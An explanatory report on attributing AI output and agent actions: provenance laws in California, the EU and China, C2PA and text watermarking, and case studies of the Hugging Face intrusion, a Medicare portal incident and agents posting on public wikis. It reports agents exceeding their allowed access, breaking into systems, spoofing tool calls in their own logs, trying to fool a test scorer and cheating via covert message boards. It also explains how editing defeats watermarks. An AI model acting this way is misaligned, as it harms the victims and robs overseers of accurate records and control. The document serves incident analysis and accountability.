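The act calls for "a unique identifier" but doesn't define what it should identify. A provider could use the session's identifier, but anyone who found two pictures from the same session could then link them. A new random number for each file would avoid this. The provider could still find the session if it had logged the number, but the act doesn't require such a log. From 2028, cameras will have to offer a similar disclosure with the manufacturer, the device and the time, but no unique identifier.

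The act's definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write text, but the disclosure covers only images, video and audio. The code and wording of a phishing page therefore need no mark, and a logo copied from the bank's real website won't have one either. But if the phisher generated a banner for the page, the disclosure in the banner should identify the provider whose system made it. This could help with a page exported from a website builder, because the bank would know which company to ask.

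Senate Bill 942 applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users, but Senate Bill 1000 removed this threshold. From January 2027, websites also may not knowingly offer for download an AI model that does not place the disclosure.

### Data about the system and data about the user

Providers must also offer a free tool that checks files for their marks. The original act, which AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) preserves, divided the data a tool might find into two kinds. "System provenance data" described the type of system that made a file, or the file's authenticity, and could not reasonably be associated with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" included personal information and any unique detail of a device, system or service that could reasonably be associated with a user. The tool had to display the system data and withhold the personal data.

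Senate Bill 1000 keeps the definition of system data but replaces the other category with "personal information", as California's privacy law defines it. The tool may display personal information only if the person it describes agrees after being warned that nobody can remove it from copies already in circulation.

It is unclear how the act classifies a session identifier, because the act doesn't specify whose ability to link the identifier to a person counts. A stranger can't connect a random number to anyone, but the provider may be able to look up the account in seconds.

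The provider also may use personal information from files submitted to the tool only as strictly necessary to comply with the act. A bank that wants the provider to find and suspend the account behind a picture should therefore contact the provider's abuse team rather than rely on the tool.

### What licensees and platforms must preserve

A company that licenses a model from its provider could switch off the mark. The 2024 act required providers to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering this. Under Senate Bill 1000, a provider that knows of the change has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system, and to report which it did. If it does neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General. Providers don't have to monitor their licensees, so an unnoticed change can last indefinitely.

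The duties of large platforms begin on January 1, 2027. They apply to social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. According to Assembly Bill 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), these platforms must detect provenance data and show users whether it identifies a file as AI-generated. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures from files that people upload, view or download.

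These rules limit attribution in two ways. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information, so an identifier that counts as personal could be lost even though the provider's name stays. Platforms can also ignore any mark that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard, including a provider's private format for session identifiers.

### The European and Chinese rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

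Unlike California's act, Article 50 covers text, but guidelines from the European Commission (2026) exclude source code. They also exclude markup languages, such as a web page's HTML, and comments that form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that Article 50 exists to prevent deception, and that code is for computers to run. The law firm William Fry warns that documentation an agent writes separately from its code probably still needs a mark.

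The guidelines also distinguish an agent's output from its actions, so a post that people will read needs a mark, but a web request or a browser click does not.

| What the agent leaves | California's hidden disclosure | EU marking |
|---|---|---|
| Image, video or audio | Required | Required |
| Long post or article | Not covered | Required |
| Documentation separate from code | Not covered | Probably required |
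| Source code, including a page's HTML | Not covered | Excluded |
| Web request or browser action | Not covered | Excluded |

Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026 and later judged adequate for showing compliance. Signatories promise to record in signed, time-stamped metadata whether content is AI-generated, and to add an imperceptible watermark, according to the press standards body IPTC (2026). The law firm Freshfields says the watermark requirement applies to text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

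None of this requires a link to a session. A watermark that is the same in every output would be enough to show that a provider's system generated a file. The code makes logging outputs optional, and the guidelines don't require a full history of each file. The code recommends including further metadata, but only if it contains no personal or commercial data, according to the law firm PLMJ. That condition might discourage a provider from adding an identifier that leads to a customer.

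China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, almost a year before the Californian and European rules. They require visible labels and metadata that attributes the output to the system that produced it, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supports them. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that complies with the EU's rules may still violate China's. The Californian and European rules seem to differ less from each other. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from the California Senate, the experts who led work on the EU code's marking rules call the two systems aligned. They are aligned on images, but California has no equivalent of the EU's rules for text, and the EU has no equivalent of California's unique identifier.

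### How Content Credentials attach to a file

C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the only technology that IPTC considers to meet the EU code's criteria for signed metadata. Its records, called manifests and known publicly as Content Credentials, can show which model made a file, what input the model received and how the file was edited afterwards.

To attach a manifest to an image, the software writes these statements and computes a digest of each, plus a digest of the image that leaves out the space the manifest will occupy. It then signs a claim that lists all these digests and places the whole manifest in the file's metadata. A reader's software verifies the signature and recomputes the digests, so it can detect a change to even one pixel.

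An editing program that supports C2PA can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so the history grows with each edit. The format also lets companies add their own statements, so a provider could include a random session identifier, which the signature would protect along with everything else.

The signature reveals changes but can't prevent the manifest from being removed. Platforms often shrink and recompress uploaded images, which creates a new file, and the manifest is lost if the software doesn't copy the metadata. Taking a screenshot also loses it. A checker can't tell whether an image without a manifest lost one or never had one. California's ban on knowingly removing manifests should help on large platforms, but it does not cover ordinary web hosting companies.

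One remedy is to store a copy of the manifest in a database and hide a short identifier in the picture's pixels. If a platform strips the metadata, a checker can still read the identifier and use it to retrieve the manifest. A short piece of code has very little room to hide the few dozen bits that an image can hide among millions of pixels.

### A watermark made of word choices

A source code file is plain text, with no separate place for metadata. Comments and commit trailers are easily lost, but a watermark in the code itself is copied along with the text.

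The best-known method for text is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023. Before a language model writes a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. The watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, and the model then picks its next token as usual. The lists change with the previous token, so a reader sees no pattern.

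The detector needs the text and the key. It recreates the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. If *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list and the text has *T* tokens, unmarked text should contain about *γT* green ones. The test measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds this number:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. The expected count by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so *z* = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

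About one in 75,000 unmarked passages would have 130 or more green tokens. A count that high is strong evidence of a watermark when checking one suspicious file, but a search through ten million unrelated files would produce about 130 false matches.

The watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in this example, *z* is about 0.3 × √*T*. A 20-token snippet would score only 1.3, which often happens by chance, while a 1,000-token file would score 9.5. A mark of this strength becomes convincing at around 200 tokens, which is the EU code's threshold.

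### From detecting a mark to naming a session

The test shows only whether the text contains the provider's mark. To identify one session among a billion, the mark must carry about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion, plus any extra bits for error correction.

A provider could give every session its own key and test a suspicious file against all of them, but at a threshold of *z* = 4.2, a billion tests would produce about 13,000 false matches. Reducing that to an average of one false match per hundred searches would require a threshold of about 6.7. If 65% of tokens are green on average, a text would need around 500 tokens for its expected score to reach that threshold, and half of the texts of that length would still fall short.

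Alternatively, the software can write the session's number into the text. It assigns each token position to one of the number's 30 bits, and the bit's value determines which half of the vocabulary gets the bonus. The detector takes a majority vote for each bit. With 210 tokens, each bit gets seven votes. If each vote is right 65% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time, and the chance that all 30 bits are right is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800.

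Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that software can repair some mistakes, but they can't overcome a lack of space. Information theory sets the limit. For a vote that is right with probability *p*, the most information a token can reliably carry is

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.65, this comes to about 0.066 bits, so 30 bits need at least 455 tokens, even with a perfect code. A 200-token passage can carry about 13 bits, enough to distinguish about 9,000 sessions.

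A 13-bit mark could still help a provider by narrowing a billion sessions to around 120,000, whose logs the provider could then compare with the passage. Even a complete session number can be linked to an account only by looking it up in the provider's records.

### Why code has little room

All of these figures depend on the model often having a real choice between tokens. It does in ordinary prose, where "large" and "big" may fit equally well, but in code the next token is often almost certain. For example, after `import numpy as`, nearly every programmer writes `np`.

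Suppose the bonus multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e² (about 7.4). If a green and a red token are equally good choices, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the right token is red and has a probability of 99%, the only green alternative rises from 1% to 7%. This strengthens the watermark very little, and the model now writes the wrong token 7% of the time, which may stop the program from working. A larger bonus would strengthen the watermark further but also cause more of these errors.

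A 200-token function might have 160 predictable tokens and 40 free choices between two good options. About half of the predictable tokens will be green by chance, and 88% of the free ones will be. That gives 115 green tokens on average and a *z* of 2.1, compared with 4.2 in the earlier example.

The detector can do better if it ignores the predictable tokens. Of the 40 free tokens, about 35 would be green, compared with 20 expected by chance, which gives a *z* of 4.8. But to identify the free tokens, the detector has to run a language model over the code, and its estimates may be off because it usually doesn't have the original prompt. The 40 free tokens still can't carry 30 bits, because at 88% accuracy they have room for only about 19.

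Code is also repetitive. If the same pair of tokens appears 12 times in a file, all 12 get the same green or red result, so counting each one would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting the pair only once avoids this but leaves fewer tokens to test.

### What survives ordinary editing

Each green list depends on the previous token, so changing one token affects two positions, its own and the next. The table applies the formula to some routine changes. It assumes that 65% of the original tokens are green, that affected or added tokens are green half the time, and that the detector reports a match when *z* is at least 4. The results are calculated averages, and they overstate how detectable the watermark is in code because many of code's tokens are predictable.

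| Change | 200 tokens: average *z* | 200 tokens: detected | 1,000 tokens: average *z* | 1,000 tokens: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 59% | 9.5 | Over 99% |
| Renamed variables affect 15% of positions | 3.6 | 33% | 8.1 | Over 99% |
| A developer rewrites 30% as one block | 3.0 | 14% | 6.6 | Over 99% |
| A formatter's changes affect 40% of positions | 2.5 | 6% | 5.7 | 96% |
| Someone pastes it into a file ten times as long | 1.3 | Under 1% | 3.0 | 16% |

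A watermark can remain detectable after heavy editing in a long file, but not in a single function. The last row is the most discouraging for code repositories, where developers constantly add short pieces of agent-written code to large files. The mark in each piece is intact, but random variation in the file's other tokens hides it. A detector could check the file piece by piece, but each additional test could produce a false match.

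Many projects run automatic formatters on every change, which adjust spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. The detector can ignore spacing, but then the spacing can't carry any of the watermark.

A session number is more fragile than the basic mark. In the 1,000-token file, the mark is still detectable 96% of the time after formatting. But the average accuracy of each vote falls from 65% to 59%, and the file's capacity falls from about 66 bits to 23, so a 30-bit session number could no longer be read reliably. Compiling the code removes this kind of watermark completely.

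### Genuine marks on other people's content

A watermark that survives editing can also survive malicious editing. Suppose someone takes a harmless 200-token function with 130 green tokens and adds 20 tokens that send passwords to a stranger. If half of the new tokens are green by chance, the function now has 140 green tokens out of 220, and *z* falls only from 4.2 to 4.0. The detector still reports the mark, correctly, because the provider's model wrote most of the function. If the mark contained a session number, it would identify a user who never asked for the harmful code.

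This kind of forgery needs no key. The provider can expose it by comparing the file with the session log, which would contain the original function without the addition. An outsider who sees only the detector's result can't tell the altered file from the original.

C2PA handles copying better because the signed claim includes the image's digest, so a checker rejects a genuine manifest that someone has moved to another image. The same check also fails after an ordinary edit by a program that doesn't support C2PA. An identifier hidden in the pixels has no such check, so a checker that uses it to retrieve a manifest still has to compare the image with the one the manifest describes.

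California's Assembly Bill 2713 lets platforms offer provenance data as a download, but only in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content.

The European Commission wants checking tools that anyone can use, ideally on their own device. This is risky for green-list watermarks because the same key creates and detects the mark. If the provider put that key in a public tool, anyone who extracted it could write text that passes as the provider's. The provider can instead keep the key on its own servers and answer queries, but then it sees every file that people want to check.

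## The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions: matching logs after the harm

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left no watermark, commit trailer or signed record that identified a session. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did to its systems, and OpenAI had logs of the agents' sessions. For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew that the two sets of logs recorded the same event.

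The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were not supposed to have internet access.

### Seven days to a match

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions by an autonomous system, but staff could not identify the model behind it. They thought it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without safeguards.

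According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal research systems. Staff connected the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the evaluation, but saw no link to Hugging Face.

The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised the agents were its own. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.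 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21.

A credential is a long random string, so the same one is unlikely to appear in two companies' records by chance. The shared credential worked much like a canary, although nobody had planted it. But some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the public internet, where two unconnected intruders could have found the same one. OpenAI's report therefore treats the credentials as a sign that the two incidents might be the same, and the server name and storage account as further support.

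Hugging Face said in its announcement that staff had extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and account names that other organisations can search for, but it listed none. If it had named the storage account, OpenAI could have searched its session logs for that name on July 16 and might have found the match sooner.

Hugging Face could close the flaws, replace the credentials and rebuild the affected machines without knowing whose agents were responsible, but only OpenAI could end the runs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents spent July 13 to 19 working their way into OpenAI's own internal networks.

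### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Their most useful source was some of the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face's staff retrieved while shutting the intrusion down. The logs came from the sandbox the agents had worked from, an isolated environment for running code that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An address in that sandbox would have led investigators to a business that had no part in the attack. The staff mapped the log entries to commands and evaluation submissions, then correlated these with Hugging Face's own logs from its API and from the machines that process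 datasets. Without the sandbox logs, they would have had to work mainly from what reached Hugging Face's systems.

Much of the data was unreadable at first because the agents had split and encrypted it. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agents' key. Searching logs for exact text can miss evidence in the same way. noze also reports that several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but that nothing combined those alerts in time.

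The volume of actions also made the investigation harder, with 7,677 on July 11 alone, 44% of the total. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so investigators had to pick out the few that mattered. Hugging Face gave this work to AI models and finished in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

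People without access to either company's logs could still learn a lot from two public repositories that the agents used to pass files. The security company HiddenLayer had found the repositories, and its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* catalogues 547 objects from them. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of these, including the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files. OpenAI had already come forward by the time HiddenLayer published the catalogue, so nobody had to identify the agents' owner from the files alone.

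### What the session transcripts added

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 session transcripts, which included the models' unedited reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised in Artifactory, the software store on OpenAI's research network.

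The board made it possible to link artifacts to sessions on a large scale. The agents wrote their messages as folder names in one part of the store, and almost all of them began with "zz". OpenAI searched its session logs for that location followed by "zz" and found 1,196 transcripts. To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

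The transcripts answered several questions that Hugging Face's evidence had left open or had answered wrongly.

| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | Session transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown on July 16 | About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | A "swarm" of short-lived sandboxes | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
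| What were they told to do? | Unknown on July 16 | Solve ExploitGym tasks, using only the intended flaw in each |
| What did they want from Hugging Face? | Probably the test's solutions | Mainly clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked |

The last row matters for deciding what went wrong. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the answers. They believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them, which OpenAI's scorer did not do, and they were looking for a way to fool it. Hugging Face inferred instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's first announcement gave the same explanation.

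The transcripts also show why a link to one session may not be enough. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] assigned work to other agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], often through other agents. An investigator who traced a harmful command to the session that ran it might therefore find that the idea came from a second session, which had received it from a third.

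These sessions were OpenAI's own tests, so there was no customer account to identify. That probably also made it easier to show outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The same access to customers' conversations would expose people who had nothing to do with the incident.

### False entries in the provider's own logs

Investigators usually check everything else against the provider's session log, but in this case some of the log's entries were false. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that agents had spoofed, so those transcripts did not match what had happened. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". Keeping the stored log out of the agents' reach, as Kainan and Hershman propose, would not have prevented this, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

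Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment, and the agent's transcript showed how it set up the trick. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. But a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed some. OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the manipulation attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

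The agents also could not reliably tell which agent had written a message on their message board, because they chose their own names and any agent could write under another's. After some cases of impersonation, they developed a scheme for signing messages cryptographically.

Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its container had been reset, and some ended too early. They recorded only approximate start and end times for each session, so the investigators had to estimate when the actions in between took place. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of API credits. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

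### One credential, many sessions

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, and it withdrew this credential from new workloads only on July 5 and 6. On July 10, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board, and agents in separate sessions reused production credentials that other agents had stolen.

It is fairly safe to infer that when an agent used one of the 14 credentials, Hugging Face's log would have pointed to the credential's owner, who had done nothing except leave it exposed. If the 700 or so attacking agents had divided the credentials evenly, each credential would have represented about 50 sessions. One agent could also use several credentials, so sorting the log by credential would have merged the work of different agents and split up the work of a single one. The shared sandbox at Modal would have caused the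 same problem when sorting by network address.

Investigators in this position have to rely on timing and content, for example by searching for the transcript that contains the exact text of a command. This may fail if two agents ran the same script at about the same time, which is possible here because the agents exchanged thousands of files.

If Artifactory had required a separate credential for each session, its log would have shown which session wrote each message. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network actions among the risks that its controls were supposed to address. But credentials issued by OpenAI could not have distinguished between agents that were using credentials stolen from someone else.

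### The Medicare statistics portal

Hugging Face knew that something had happened, but the affected agency in Australia learned of the intrusion there from the company whose agent was responsible, almost three months after it occurred.

OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This was between 4 and 5 am on June 19 in Canberra, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

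OpenAI documented the incident internally by August 12, during a review of old agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses to receive security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed a vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The government had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

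| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian time) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | July 9 to 13 | June 19 |
| Victim noticed | By July 13 | September 11, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | July 19 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI told the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 by the prime minister |

People still disagree about what the agent did. Albanese said it got around blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests and accessed non-public files without authorisation. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, checked archived copies of the portal's code and found that it sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. The "internal" file names might have come from code the site published, and the files written to the server might have been ordinary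 chart images. When the article appeared on September 25, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not check either account.

Newer evidence favours the government's account on one point. In November, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and journalists have also obtained OpenAI's email of September 10. In that email, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file and read it back. This goes beyond viewing open pages, and the test file was created deliberately and was not a chart image. But the email is consistent with Martin's finding that no login blocked the agent. The session log should show what the portal refused and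 how the agent responded, which would help establish whether the agent bypassed an access control.

### Why OpenAI did not look sooner

In both cases, OpenAI's logs contained the relevant sessions from the start, but the company lacked a reason to search them for a particular victim. Hugging Face's announcement could have given it one, but OpenAI first treated the news as a possible threat to its own data. In Australia, nobody could have asked OpenAI to search, because the agency had not noticed the intrusion.

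OpenAI's staff had also seen parts of the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders to a security alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. When Artifactory failed on July 4, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The rebuild erased the messages, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

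Providers can depend less on outside complaints if software reads the logs as they come in. OpenAI now has models monitor agents' reasoning and actions, and estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI had already studied that incident closely, the estimate doesn't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

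Reviewing old logs is slower. OpenAI found the Medicare session in a search that covered billions of runs. In September, the nonprofit lab Transluce used public records to link OpenAI's agents to more probing of websites in May and June. OpenAI told Martin that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already examining, and that it expected the review to take months.

### What the reporting deadlines would have changed

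California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not have applied to either intrusion.

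OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case a day after it made the connection, which would have met both the 72-hour and 15-day limits. Counting from August 12, those limits would have run out on August 15 and August 27, so the company's email to Services Australia, sent two weeks after the second date, would have missed both.

However, the Californian deadline applies only to a short list of incidents. Most involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The list also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

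The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify under that last heading because the agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and that the danger was far from catastrophic. The Medicare case probably doesn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and nothing made public so far suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI.

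Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in California, whom the deadline does not require to pass it on to an agency in Canberra. The 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so they would not have started during the first eight weeks after the agent entered the Medicare portal, when the session in OpenAI's logs had not been read.

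## Anonymous wiki posts attributed to OpenAI agents

OpenAI could eventually recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion because it had their session logs. Four outside researchers who came across a different group of agents in late August 2026 had only what the agents had written on public wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit, and one wiki's public record of its visitors. Their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published on September 4, attributes about 18,000 posts to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day.

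### The posts and the tasks

Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents first managed to edit it on May 24. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator first cleaned up the wiki on June 2 and that it received about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The agents stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a last burst of edits on July 1 and 2.

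The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They pooled answers and tips on the wiki, which helped them cheat. Von Arx and colleagues don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing, and they think these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Published counts of the posts differ. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts there. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026), the published dataset has 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, under 3,103 names. Ars Technica's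 *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names.

The figures probably differ partly because some cover only DseWiki, while the agents used several sites. The researchers also had to decide which edits came from agents. Some deleted posts can't be recovered, because DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters and Fractal, another of the sites, saves only those of more than 100.

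### Clues to who ran the agents

The researchers inferred that the writers were AI agents because of their superhuman speed and intense focus on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. The writers also called themselves and each other agents. It was harder to establish which company ran them.

About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because anyone can type a name and a model can be mistaken about which company made it. These agents had also impersonated the wiki's moderators. But they were writing for each other on a site that hardly anyone read, so they had little reason to pretend to be from OpenAI.

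Public server logs showed that much of the activity, reportedly 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits, came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. A share that high suggests a single large operation rather than many unrelated people, but it doesn't show who ran it. Azure rents servers to many customers, and an IP address in its network identifies only Microsoft. Microsoft's records could show which customer was using an address at a given time, but outsiders can't read them. Some of the agents' traffic came through other clouds and through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address.

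Addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, the day before the agents stopped. If that visit was unrelated to the stop and equally likely on any of the 30 days from May 24 to June 22, the chance of its falling on June 21 was one in 30. But the surge that began on June 16 made the wiki more conspicuous, and if it attracted the visitor, the chance was about one in seven. Another 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited on June 26, when there was nothing new to read, which looks more like an internal investigation than coincidence.

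Visits from an OpenAI address don't always come from an OpenAI employee, however. OpenAI says ChatGPT may open a web page when a user asks it a question, so a moderator who asked ChatGPT about the strange posts could have caused one. OpenAI publishes the addresses that its crawler GPTBot uses, and lists like this help investigators exclude automated visits. Seetharaman and Satter describe the visitors as employees, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, refers more cautiously to people or entities tied to OpenAI.

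The tasks had numbered questions, strict time limits and obscure statistics, which suggested an AI company's test. One page was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". But any company that tests research agents could have set such questions.

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had not done what people intended. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. OpenAI can read the sessions, and it had nothing to gain by taking the blame for another company's agents. In its statement, however, the company addressed the incident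 as a whole and did not verify each of the 18,000 posts.

### How weak clues add up

Before OpenAI's acknowledgment, the case rested on several clues that were each open to another explanation. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them. For each clue, an investigator estimates how likely it would be if OpenAI ran the agents and how likely if another company did, and divides the first number by the second. If the clues are independent, then

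odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × …

where each *r* is one of these ratios. Suppose that five companies were equally likely at the outset, so the odds on OpenAI were 1 to 4, or 20%. The percentages for each clue below are invented to show the method.

| Clue | If OpenAI's agents | If another company's | Ratio | Running probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-like tasks | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
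| Azure addresses | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Names suggesting OpenAI | 50% | 5% | 10 | 88% |
| OpenAI visit just before the stop | 50% | 10% | 5 | 97% |

With these numbers, the Azure addresses alone would put the probability that the agents were OpenAI's below 50%. The tasks help to show that a company was involved, but they would not help to identify which one.

The rule overstates the evidence if one cause could have produced several of the clues. A hoaxer could have rented servers from Azure, chosen names that mentioned OpenAI and made up the tasks, so the three clues together are little better evidence against a hoax than one alone. The hoaxer could also have prompted the visit by sending OpenAI a link. Stronger evidence against a hoax is that it would have taken thousands of edits a day on a nearly abandoned website, and that nobody drew public attention to the edits for more than two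 months.

### Finding the same agents on other sites

Within hours of the report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had fed its data to an AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Satter and Seetharaman describe three common search methods in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*: matching identical strings of data left at around the same time, matching identical or similar usernames, and looking for the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer in Iowa.

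An identical long string is the strongest of these clues, because two unconnected writers are very unlikely to both come up with "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". A similar username is weaker, and a shared question is weaker still, because students and health researchers also look up cancer statistics. Two AI companies could also use the same test questions, in which case a match would identify the test but not the company.

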